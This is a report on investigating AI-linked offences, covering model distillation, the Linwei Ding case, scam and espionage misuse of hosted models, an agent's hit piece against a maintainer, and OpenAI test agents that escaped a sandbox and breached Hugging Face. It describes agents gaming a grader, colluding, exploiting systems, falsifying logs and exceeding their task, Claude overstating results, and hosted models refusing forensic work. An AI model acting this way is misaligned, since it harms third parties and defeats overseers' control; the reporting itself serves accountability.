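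The copy is a new model with its own weights, and it learns only what the collected answers can teach it. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can preserve selected skills. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

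Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. In a June letter to American senators and officials, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

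Anthropic could count these exchanges because they took place on its own service. It explains that a single such prompt can look innocent, but that tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

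Detection did not end the copying. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic also added a feature in October that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

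The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them, and Alibaba had no comment on the letter. Chinese officials responded to their American counterparts at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

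The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. American agencies took a similar view in an advisory of 8 September that named six Chinese firms. But the number of exchanges shows how much a developer asked and gives little indication of how much its model learned from the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

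For policing, it matters more whether the copied models have safeguards. Anthropic says they are unlikely to, which is plausible because a developer that collects answers about programming collects few refusals. Moonshot published K3, a model that anyone can download, five months after Anthropic accused it of copying from Claude. If the accusation is true, K3 may contain some of what Moonshot took, though nobody has shown how much.

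It is also unclear whether distillation breaks any law. Reuters states that it is not illegal in itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, considers copyright, contract, unfair competition and trade secrets and finds that none fits distillation well. Contract is usually the strongest claim, because customers agree to terms of service that forbid distillation, but those terms do not bind anyone who never accepted them. The firm also finds the complaint odd coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

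Since the courts offer so little, Anthropic has turned to governments. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on open-weight models. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. It does not ask for a ban on open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya thinks the structure is right but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone, because a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small team. It considers the chip limits the most enforceable part, since chips are scarce and physical while software costs almost nothing to copy. In Congress, two senators planned an amendment to sanction or blacklist Chinese firms that improperly train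 on American models' output.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Criminal law applies more clearly when an employee takes files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he uploaded confidential documents to his personal account on Google's cloud service, and prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of them at trial. The documents covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). This technology is used to train large models, but the charges did not concern any model's weights.

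Ding was founding Zhisuan, a company in China, while he still worked at Google. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his ID card at the office so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him for the thefts to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was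 zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Business Today puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the decision to overturn the espionage counts.

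Ordinary policing worked here in the sense that investigators identified the thief and a court punished him. They could do so because Ding was a known employee who left records on his employer's systems and could be tried in an American court. A hacker employed by a foreign state would probably never stand trial, and a year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on what he steals.

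Stolen secrets are hard to recover because the thief can keep copies. Google still had its documents, but it had lost control over who else had them. A court can order a defendant to delete the copies that investigators find, but it can't establish that there are no others. Almost two years passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment, which left time to make more. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that even a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the knowledge. Stolen weights would be easier to identify, because they are a definite set of files and investigators could recognise an unaltered copy. But each copy would be complete and ready to run, so if investigators missed one, the thief would still have the whole model.

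The US government has since tried to make the stolen knowledge harder to profit from. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms connected with MiraclePlus. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan money in return for a share of the company, but MiraclePlus denies ever having invested in it. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may include freezing the firms' American assets and restricting their banking. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

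## Tracing the person behind an AI system: hosted models, self-run models and an anonymous agent

A customer of a hosted model leaves a trail on somebody else's systems, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Every request arrives under an account that somebody opened and usually paid for, so the provider can see what the customer does with the model. The provider can also cut off an offender by closing the account.

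### A scam network that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned earlier that year. The first lead came from WhatsApp. OpenAI then examined the accounts and concluded that the network very likely operated from Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

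The chats covered most stages of the fraud. Scammers invented dating profiles, investment experts and police officers, and had ChatGPT write or translate their messages to targets. They generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They told victims to pay either a fine for a crime they had not committed or a deposit to unlock a reward, and then to send a screenshot of the transfer.

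OpenAI could also see the office work behind the fraud. Staff used ChatGPT to record workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations touched on escape attempts, apparent detention, and whether people trafficked into the compound could face charges for the scams. A scam victim could not have told the police any of this, having seen only a conversation with an invented person.

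The chats were less useful for measuring the harm. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. The scammers wrote about individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total. It also can't tell which of the people typing were criminals and which were captives, so tracing a message to a particular desk may lead police to somebody working there under threat.

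OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to keep the same people from returning, and passed "relevant indicators" to other companies and to the authorities. It doesn't list these indicators, but in security work the term usually covers details such as email addresses, phone numbers and web domains, which others can search for in their own records. OpenAI doesn't name the authorities or report any arrests. The scammers could still look for another tool after the ban.

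### GTG-1002 and the pattern behind innocent requests

The spies described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) were more careful than the scammers, who asked for obviously suspicious things such as a forged passport. Anthropic detected the spies, whom it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

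The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the software did not show Claude the plan that connected them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and using it to get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

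Anthropic's systems eventually detected the activity because it went on for so long. The traffic showed that a machine was doing the work. At the peak, several requests arrived per second, faster than anyone can type. The accounts also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining anything to a reader.

Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. Banning an account at once protects the next target, but it also warns the offender that they have been noticed. Police who want to identify everyone involved may prefer to delay the ban, but the provider would then be knowingly running the attacker's software.

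The bans could not undo what Claude had already done. In one intrusion it had created a hidden user account so the attackers could return, and Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams. Only the victims could cut off this access, so notifying them mattered as much as the bans.

Investigators need to check even a complete log. Claude often overstated its results to its operators, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. An investigator who trusted the log would count break-ins that never happened. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

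The identity of the attackers is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic says that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002, but the report as first published does not set out the evidence for this. The group relied mainly on free security software that anyone can download, which gives investigators less to compare with earlier attacks than custom-made malware would. Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping its evidence private, since publishing it would teach offenders what to hide, but a court would still need to see it.

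### What providers miss

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, a limitation that matters more as offenders combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers over 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, reports that a growing number appeared to use several models. One, a probably Russian propaganda operation that had returned after an earlier disruption, used ChatGPT to write video prompts. Each provider has only part of the evidence, which may look harmless on its own, so companies need to share what they find, as the WhatsApp lead shows.

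An episode in 2026 suggests that providers may also have only a vague idea of who owns an account, even when they have a detailed record of what it did. That summer, American export controls required an AI company to cut off foreign users. The company could not separate them from domestic users at short notice, according to the University of Surrey, so it disabled the affected models for everyone until the controls were lifted on 1 July. An investigator with time and a suspect account can learn much more than an automatic check on millions of customers would reveal.

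### The same fraud on a self-run model

If the Poipet network had run its own model, WhatsApp might still have noticed the scam accounts, but OpenAI would have had no information about the chats. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 analysis by the British security institute RUSI, explains how easily a group could switch to running its own model and what that would cost.

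Removing the model's refusals would cost almost nothing. Palisade Research, which RUSI cites, spent less than a dollar removing them from a small version of Meta's Llama 3. But RUSI estimates that the computers needed for a model such as Kimi K3 cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Buying therefore becomes cheaper after seven or eight months, not counting electricity and staff. A large scam compound might be able to afford that, but it probably wouldn't need such a large model, because a much smaller one can translate messages and write romantic ones.

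A group can also use an open-weight model without running it. Companies known as inference providers host these models and charge for access, often using rented chips. They could screen requests as OpenAI does, but nothing compels them to. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five such companies, and none described a compulsory filter on every prompt and answer. Where a filter existed, customers generally had to switch it on or add it themselves. The companies may do more than they document. Even so, an offender can try one after another until a request goes through, but the company that accepts it has a customer account and payments that police can ask about.

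With a self-run model, the evidence moves to other places:

| Evidence | Hosted model | Self-run on rented computers | Self-run on the operator's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | With the model provider | On the rented machine, if the operator keeps them | On the operator's machine, if the operator keeps them |
| Payments | To the model provider | To the company that rents out the computers | To whoever sold the hardware |
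| Network traffic | To the provider and to victims | To the rented machine and to victims | To victims |
| Seized phones and computers | Useful, but the provider has its own record of the chats | May hold the only copy of the chats outside the rented machine | May hold the only copy of the chats |
| Victims' messages and bank records | Available | Available | Available |

The last row is the most encouraging for police. A scam has to reach its victims and collect their money, so messages stay on the victims' phones, and banks or cryptocurrency exchanges record the transfers. The advertisements for "chatter" jobs would also still be on social media. Detectives followed this kind of evidence long before language models. But police would lose their view of the business from the inside, including the records of debts and fines that pointed to forced labour, unless they reached the compound and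 seized its machines. They would also lose the quick remedy of an account ban.

Espionage investigations depend more heavily on the provider, because a spy does not ask the victim for money and the victim may never notice the theft. Without Anthropic's logs, investigators in the GTG-1002 case would have had to start from traces on about 30 separate networks and work out that they were connected. The speed of the attack might still have revealed that a machine was involved, since a target's own systems can also count requests per second.

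RUSI notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, but the published cases would lean towards closed models even if criminals did not prefer them. OpenAI and Anthropic look for abuse on their servers and publish what they find, whereas nobody can do the same for self-run models. When police find a fraudulent message, they may have no reason to ask whether a model wrote it, or which one. Criminals may still prefer closed models, because they are capable and easy to use.

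Investigators can sometimes recognise the use of AI from its output. RUSI cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded with high confidence that they had used AI to develop the exploit. Such a finding helps explain how someone made a tool, but police need other evidence to identify that person.

### British powers to collect the evidence

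RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely, so that guidance and working relationships already exist when police need them. The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act, became law on 29 November 2016 (Home Office, *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, 2026), before companies sold access to large language models.

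The Act lets the authorities require telecommunications companies and internet providers to keep data and hand it over. A company that runs a model to answer prompts, or only rents out chips, is not obviously a telecommunications company, although a court might read the Act broadly enough to include it. Police can also get evidence with ordinary search warrants and production orders if they know whom to serve and can make the recipient comply. Neither condition is easy to meet when the computers are in Cambodia.

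If the records exist only on the offender's machine, police may want to break into it remotely. The Act allows this, known as equipment interference, under a warrant. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* describes these powers as ambiguous. Forensic technicians follow established procedures when they copy a seized phone, so that a court can trust the copy, but no comparable procedures exist for official hacking. This gap would be serious for a running agent, because its memory and instructions change as it works, and a clumsy intrusion could alter the evidence or prompt the agent to react.

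The EncroChat prosecutions show that the admissibility of evidence can depend on how police obtain it. French police hacked an encrypted phone network that criminals used, and British prosecutors relied on the messages. British law generally keeps intercepted communications out of court, so defendants argued that police had intercepted theirs. The Court of Appeal admitted the messages because it held that police had taken them from storage on the phones, not during transmission. The same dispute could arise if police copy prompts from a rented server while a scammer in another building is sending them. Computer Weekly's article recommends allowing intercepted material as evidence to end such disputes.

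### MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator nobody could name

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun tried to contribute code to matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to a post by Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The maintainers had received so many poor contributions from coding agents that they now required a human who could show an understanding of the changes, so Shambaugh closed the agent's request. The agent responded by researching him and publishing an 1,100-word attack on his character.

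There were early signs that the author was a machine. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, pointed to a string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, as OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains, but can send requests to hosted models. So MJ Rathbun was a self-run agent that relied on other companies' models.

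*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of a series on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, describes how he then investigated with public data. A reader showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, where the dispute took place. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which no person does, and had published the attack about eight hours in. Shambaugh also looked at when the account was active each day, hoping for a clue to where its operator lived, but the agent was mostly answering other people, so the pattern probably reflected the habits of American users.

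He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. To guard against impostors, he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This tests a claimant's control of the agent without revealing their identity.

In mid-February someone came forward and described the agent as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that the operator told him the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did. His account does not identify the models or the providers. Whether or not the operator intended secrecy, this split the record of the agent's activity among companies,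 whereas GTG-1002 had hidden its purpose from Claude by dividing its work into small tasks.

The operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but let the agent run for six days afterwards.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The long session supports the first explanation, as does the speed with which the agent produced posts of about a thousand words. The operator's statement also has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe from the agent's posts, so the two texts probably have different authors. However, the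 operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and may have invented the whole account. Shambaugh was the victim of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation as carefully as the evidence for it.

The file that set the agent's personality makes the question harder. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and not to be an asshole. It contained no jailbreak. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Police who seized a human gang's written orders could reasonably assume that a person had written them, but with an agent like this they would first have to establish which lines came from the operator. That could decide whether anyone is liable.

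Shambaugh calls the agent "untraceable", which is true for a victim who has only public data. A court or a police force with the right powers could have asked GitHub how the account was opened and each model provider who had paid for the requests. Their records might have led only to false names and prepaid cards, but nobody has shown that they did. The attack may also have been grounds for a civil lawsuit but not a crime, in which case police would not have asked. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

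The agent became inactive after Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down. He also asked GitHub to keep the account's pages online as a public record. He depended on the operator's cooperation to stop the agent, and victims of the Poipet scammers could hardly expect such cooperation from them.

### Would identifiers for agents help?

Shambaugh wants rules for identifying AI agents and tracing them to the people responsible, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Alan Chan and co-authors had already proposed a version of this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would get its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up linked information, such as whether the system has a safety certificate. An investigator could use it to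 find out whom to question after an incident, and a victim could find out whom to ask to switch the system off.

MJ Rathbun had a name and was open about being an AI, but nothing reliably linked it to a person. If it had carried a registered identifier, Shambaugh could have contacted the operator on the first day, without posting appeals on his blog. A registrar could forward complaints and disclose the operator's name only when a court ordered it, which would also answer Shambaugh's worry about witch hunts.

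A careless operator might well register, particularly if OpenClaw handled registration during installation, but a criminal has no reason to. The Poipet scammers used AI to pose as lovers and police officers, and a label identifying their messages as AI output would have ruined the fraud. They could also cheat if a registrar accepted a photograph of a passport as proof of identity, because they already knew how to fake one.

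Identifiers could still be effective against people who do not register, because services can refuse unidentified agents. GitHub could require an identifier before an agent submits code, and a bank could do the same before an agent moves money. Chan and co-authors expect demand for identifiers to come partly from such services, and consider identifiers most justified where an agent makes payments or contacts real people. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement, a small example of refusal, kept the agent's code out but did not prevent the agent from publishing its complaint elsewhere.

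A service has to recognise unidentified agents before it can refuse them. An agent that uses a person's account and works at a human pace may look like that person. The service could ask everyone without an agent identifier to prove that they are human, but this would burden millions of honest users and could end anonymity for people who need it. People also pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

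Identifiers therefore seem most useful on services, such as payments, that already check their customers and where being refused is a serious setback. They would do little against fraud on an open messaging service. Someone could also steal a valid identifier, or copy it along with the agent. Signed actions, which Ansari rates highly, would make a forgery easier to detect unless the thief also got the signing key.

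### Who in the police would do this work

Providers, platforms and a volunteer programmer did most of the investigating in these cases. Police would have to take over where the work requires a warrant or an arrest, and they may not have enough trained people. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* reported in November 2025 that few US police academies teach cadets to recognise AI or computer crime. This claim comes from two futurists, Ian Khan and Marc Goodman, rather than a survey of academies, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap. The article argues more persuasively that local forces have the training and money to pursue one case at a time, while a single AI-assisted fraud can reach victims in many places at once. The work then falls to federal agencies, which need help from foreign police to act against groups abroad.

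Teaching police to use AI also doesn't necessarily teach them to investigate crimes involving AI. Axios mentions that Miami Dade College will train cadets with an AI assistant, which may make them better at routine police work without teaching them how to get logs from a model provider or preserve the memory of a running agent.

Britain has made a similar choice. In 2025 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI crime taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. The government has since set up a National Centre for AI in Policing, but RUSI's *Police.AI*, from February 2026, describes it as a body meant to help forces use AI themselves, for tasks ranging from predictive analysis to support for investigations. The government also plans to merge the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism police and regional organised crime units into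 a new National Police Service. In February it had not yet settled the structure of that service, including which part would investigate AI crime.

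## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: how an AI offence was found and stopped

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that protect its public products. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection.

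Unlike the operator of MJ Rathbun, who stayed anonymous, OpenAI identified itself and had kept extensive records. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have each published an account, and these show who acted at each step, how long it took and what they needed.

### What the agents did

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could reach an internal server that supplied them with software, and from 8 July they used it to leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the unsolved 198. They also reached the internet through the server by exploiting previously unreported flaws.

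METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and persuaded them to do experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

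The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents used access keys that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data to get into its internal systems and spread through them. They copied private source code and read five datasets connected with security tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the models the public downloads.

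### Detection

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security signals that matter. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and staff cut off the agents' network access on the Monday, about two and a half days later. Accounts differ on why nobody reacted sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several security tools raised signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did combine them but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face's first disclosure fits the second account better, since it credits the combination of signals with revealing the break-in. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

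OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the software server. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, replaced it, blocked the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

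Eleven more days passed before an alarm led OpenAI to stop the test. That alarm, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signals. The June alarm was one it failed to act on, because its tools and staff found the right test on the right server and OpenAI then let the test continue.

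Other activity went unnoticed for much longer. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says there was no evidence of a breach in that case. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its disclosure described the use of one stolen access key, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further. Outsiders have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and on a disused German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had made them public.

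The UK's AI Security Institute also had trouble with live internet access in its July tests, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI called these incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack. A set of 122 runs is small enough for people to check each one, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. It therefore depended on automated monitors to flag what staff should check.

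### Attribution

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was a system of AI agents, because thousands of small actions had come from many short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether somebody had jailbroken a hosted model or was running an open-weight one. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and asked outside forensic specialists for help.

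OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered the link to the break-in on 20 July, while investigating its own alarm. Its staff found Hugging Face access keys among the files in an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those keys after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's software server.

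Once OpenAI started looking, it identified its agents in about a day, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face. Each company held records that the other lacked, and both were willing to compare them. Hugging Face's quick disclosure probably also helped, because OpenAI's staff already knew of a break-in that the keys might be connected to. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

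### Evidence, and the models that refused to read it

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, too many to work through by hand. Some came from its own systems and others from a third party's machine that the agents had used as a base. Its investigators first tried hosted models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but these refused to analyse the records.

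The investigators instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline in hours, rather than the days it would normally have taken, and decode the agents' disguised traffic. After decoding, they found four times as many stolen keys and passwords as a simple search of the logs had turned up. Running the model themselves also meant that they didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen keys outside the company.

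Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SANS, which trains security staff, agrees with this advice and warns against relying on a provider's procedure for granting exceptions. The advice seems sensible, since an attacker who is still inside can do more damage while an investigator waits for approval. But a small company may not have the computers or staff to run such a model.

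The records were also confusing. SANS describes them as full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware, so investigators had to work out which files were dangerous and which were only part of the exercise. However, SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team retrieved 510 files from two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage. These files covered only about eight and a half hours of the attack but included the agents' tools and the results of their commands.

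Only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. It gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing it, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, and went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated grader worked, because they feared it would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. These agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway to help the other agents. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack much as it looked from the outside, as an attempt to steal the answers.

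This evidence also has weaknesses. The agents had practised falsifying the records of their actions, and the investigators found successful falsifications in about 7% of transcripts. These were all small tests and easy to spot, but better forgeries would be harder to find. The investigators had six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

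OpenAI supplied the data and had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators took no payment and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not examine how well OpenAI responded. METR wants later investigations to establish which part of a model's training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company.

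### Shutdown

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. This got the agents out of its systems but did not shut any of them down. The attack was already weakening. OpenAI had given each agent a limited budget, and by the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified.

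Agents in other runs kept working inside OpenAI. On 19 July some of them, running on a different unreleased model, found code and key material that earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to regain administrator control. Ending the earlier runs had therefore not removed the danger, because other agents could still use what the earlier ones had learned and stored.

OpenAI's staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early the next day they deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI owned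 the model and had full authority over its research systems, but it still took ten days from the alarm to find the last version.

### How a cooperating developer failed to prevent the attack

OpenAI tests its models, trains them to refuse harmful requests and monitors much of their use, so it would normally count as a cooperating developer. It had all three model-level controls available in July, but none prevented the offence.

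Testing created the opportunity for the attack because the models' safeguards were off and only the sandbox protected the public. In later experiments, OpenAI restored the instructions and software it uses in its public products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result from the company's own tests suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. It is also consistent with the attack having come from a research environment and not from ChatGPT.

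Training had made the behaviour more likely. In one exercise OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program it could not see. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing beyond the limits of a task became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Belrose and Pope are right that a developer can adjust every weight towards the behaviour it rewards, but training will also teach the model to cheat if the developer rewards right answers regardless of how the model got them.

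Internal readout could have given the earliest warning, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents and had not properly extended it to research. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible, though it made this claim already knowing what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

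A developer that cooperates in general can still leave one model in one test without effective control. Checking that a company has the right policies would not reveal this. An inspector would need to know which systems each control covers, who receives the alarms and whether that person has the authority to stop an expensive experiment. OpenAI has since promised that staff will pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alarm.

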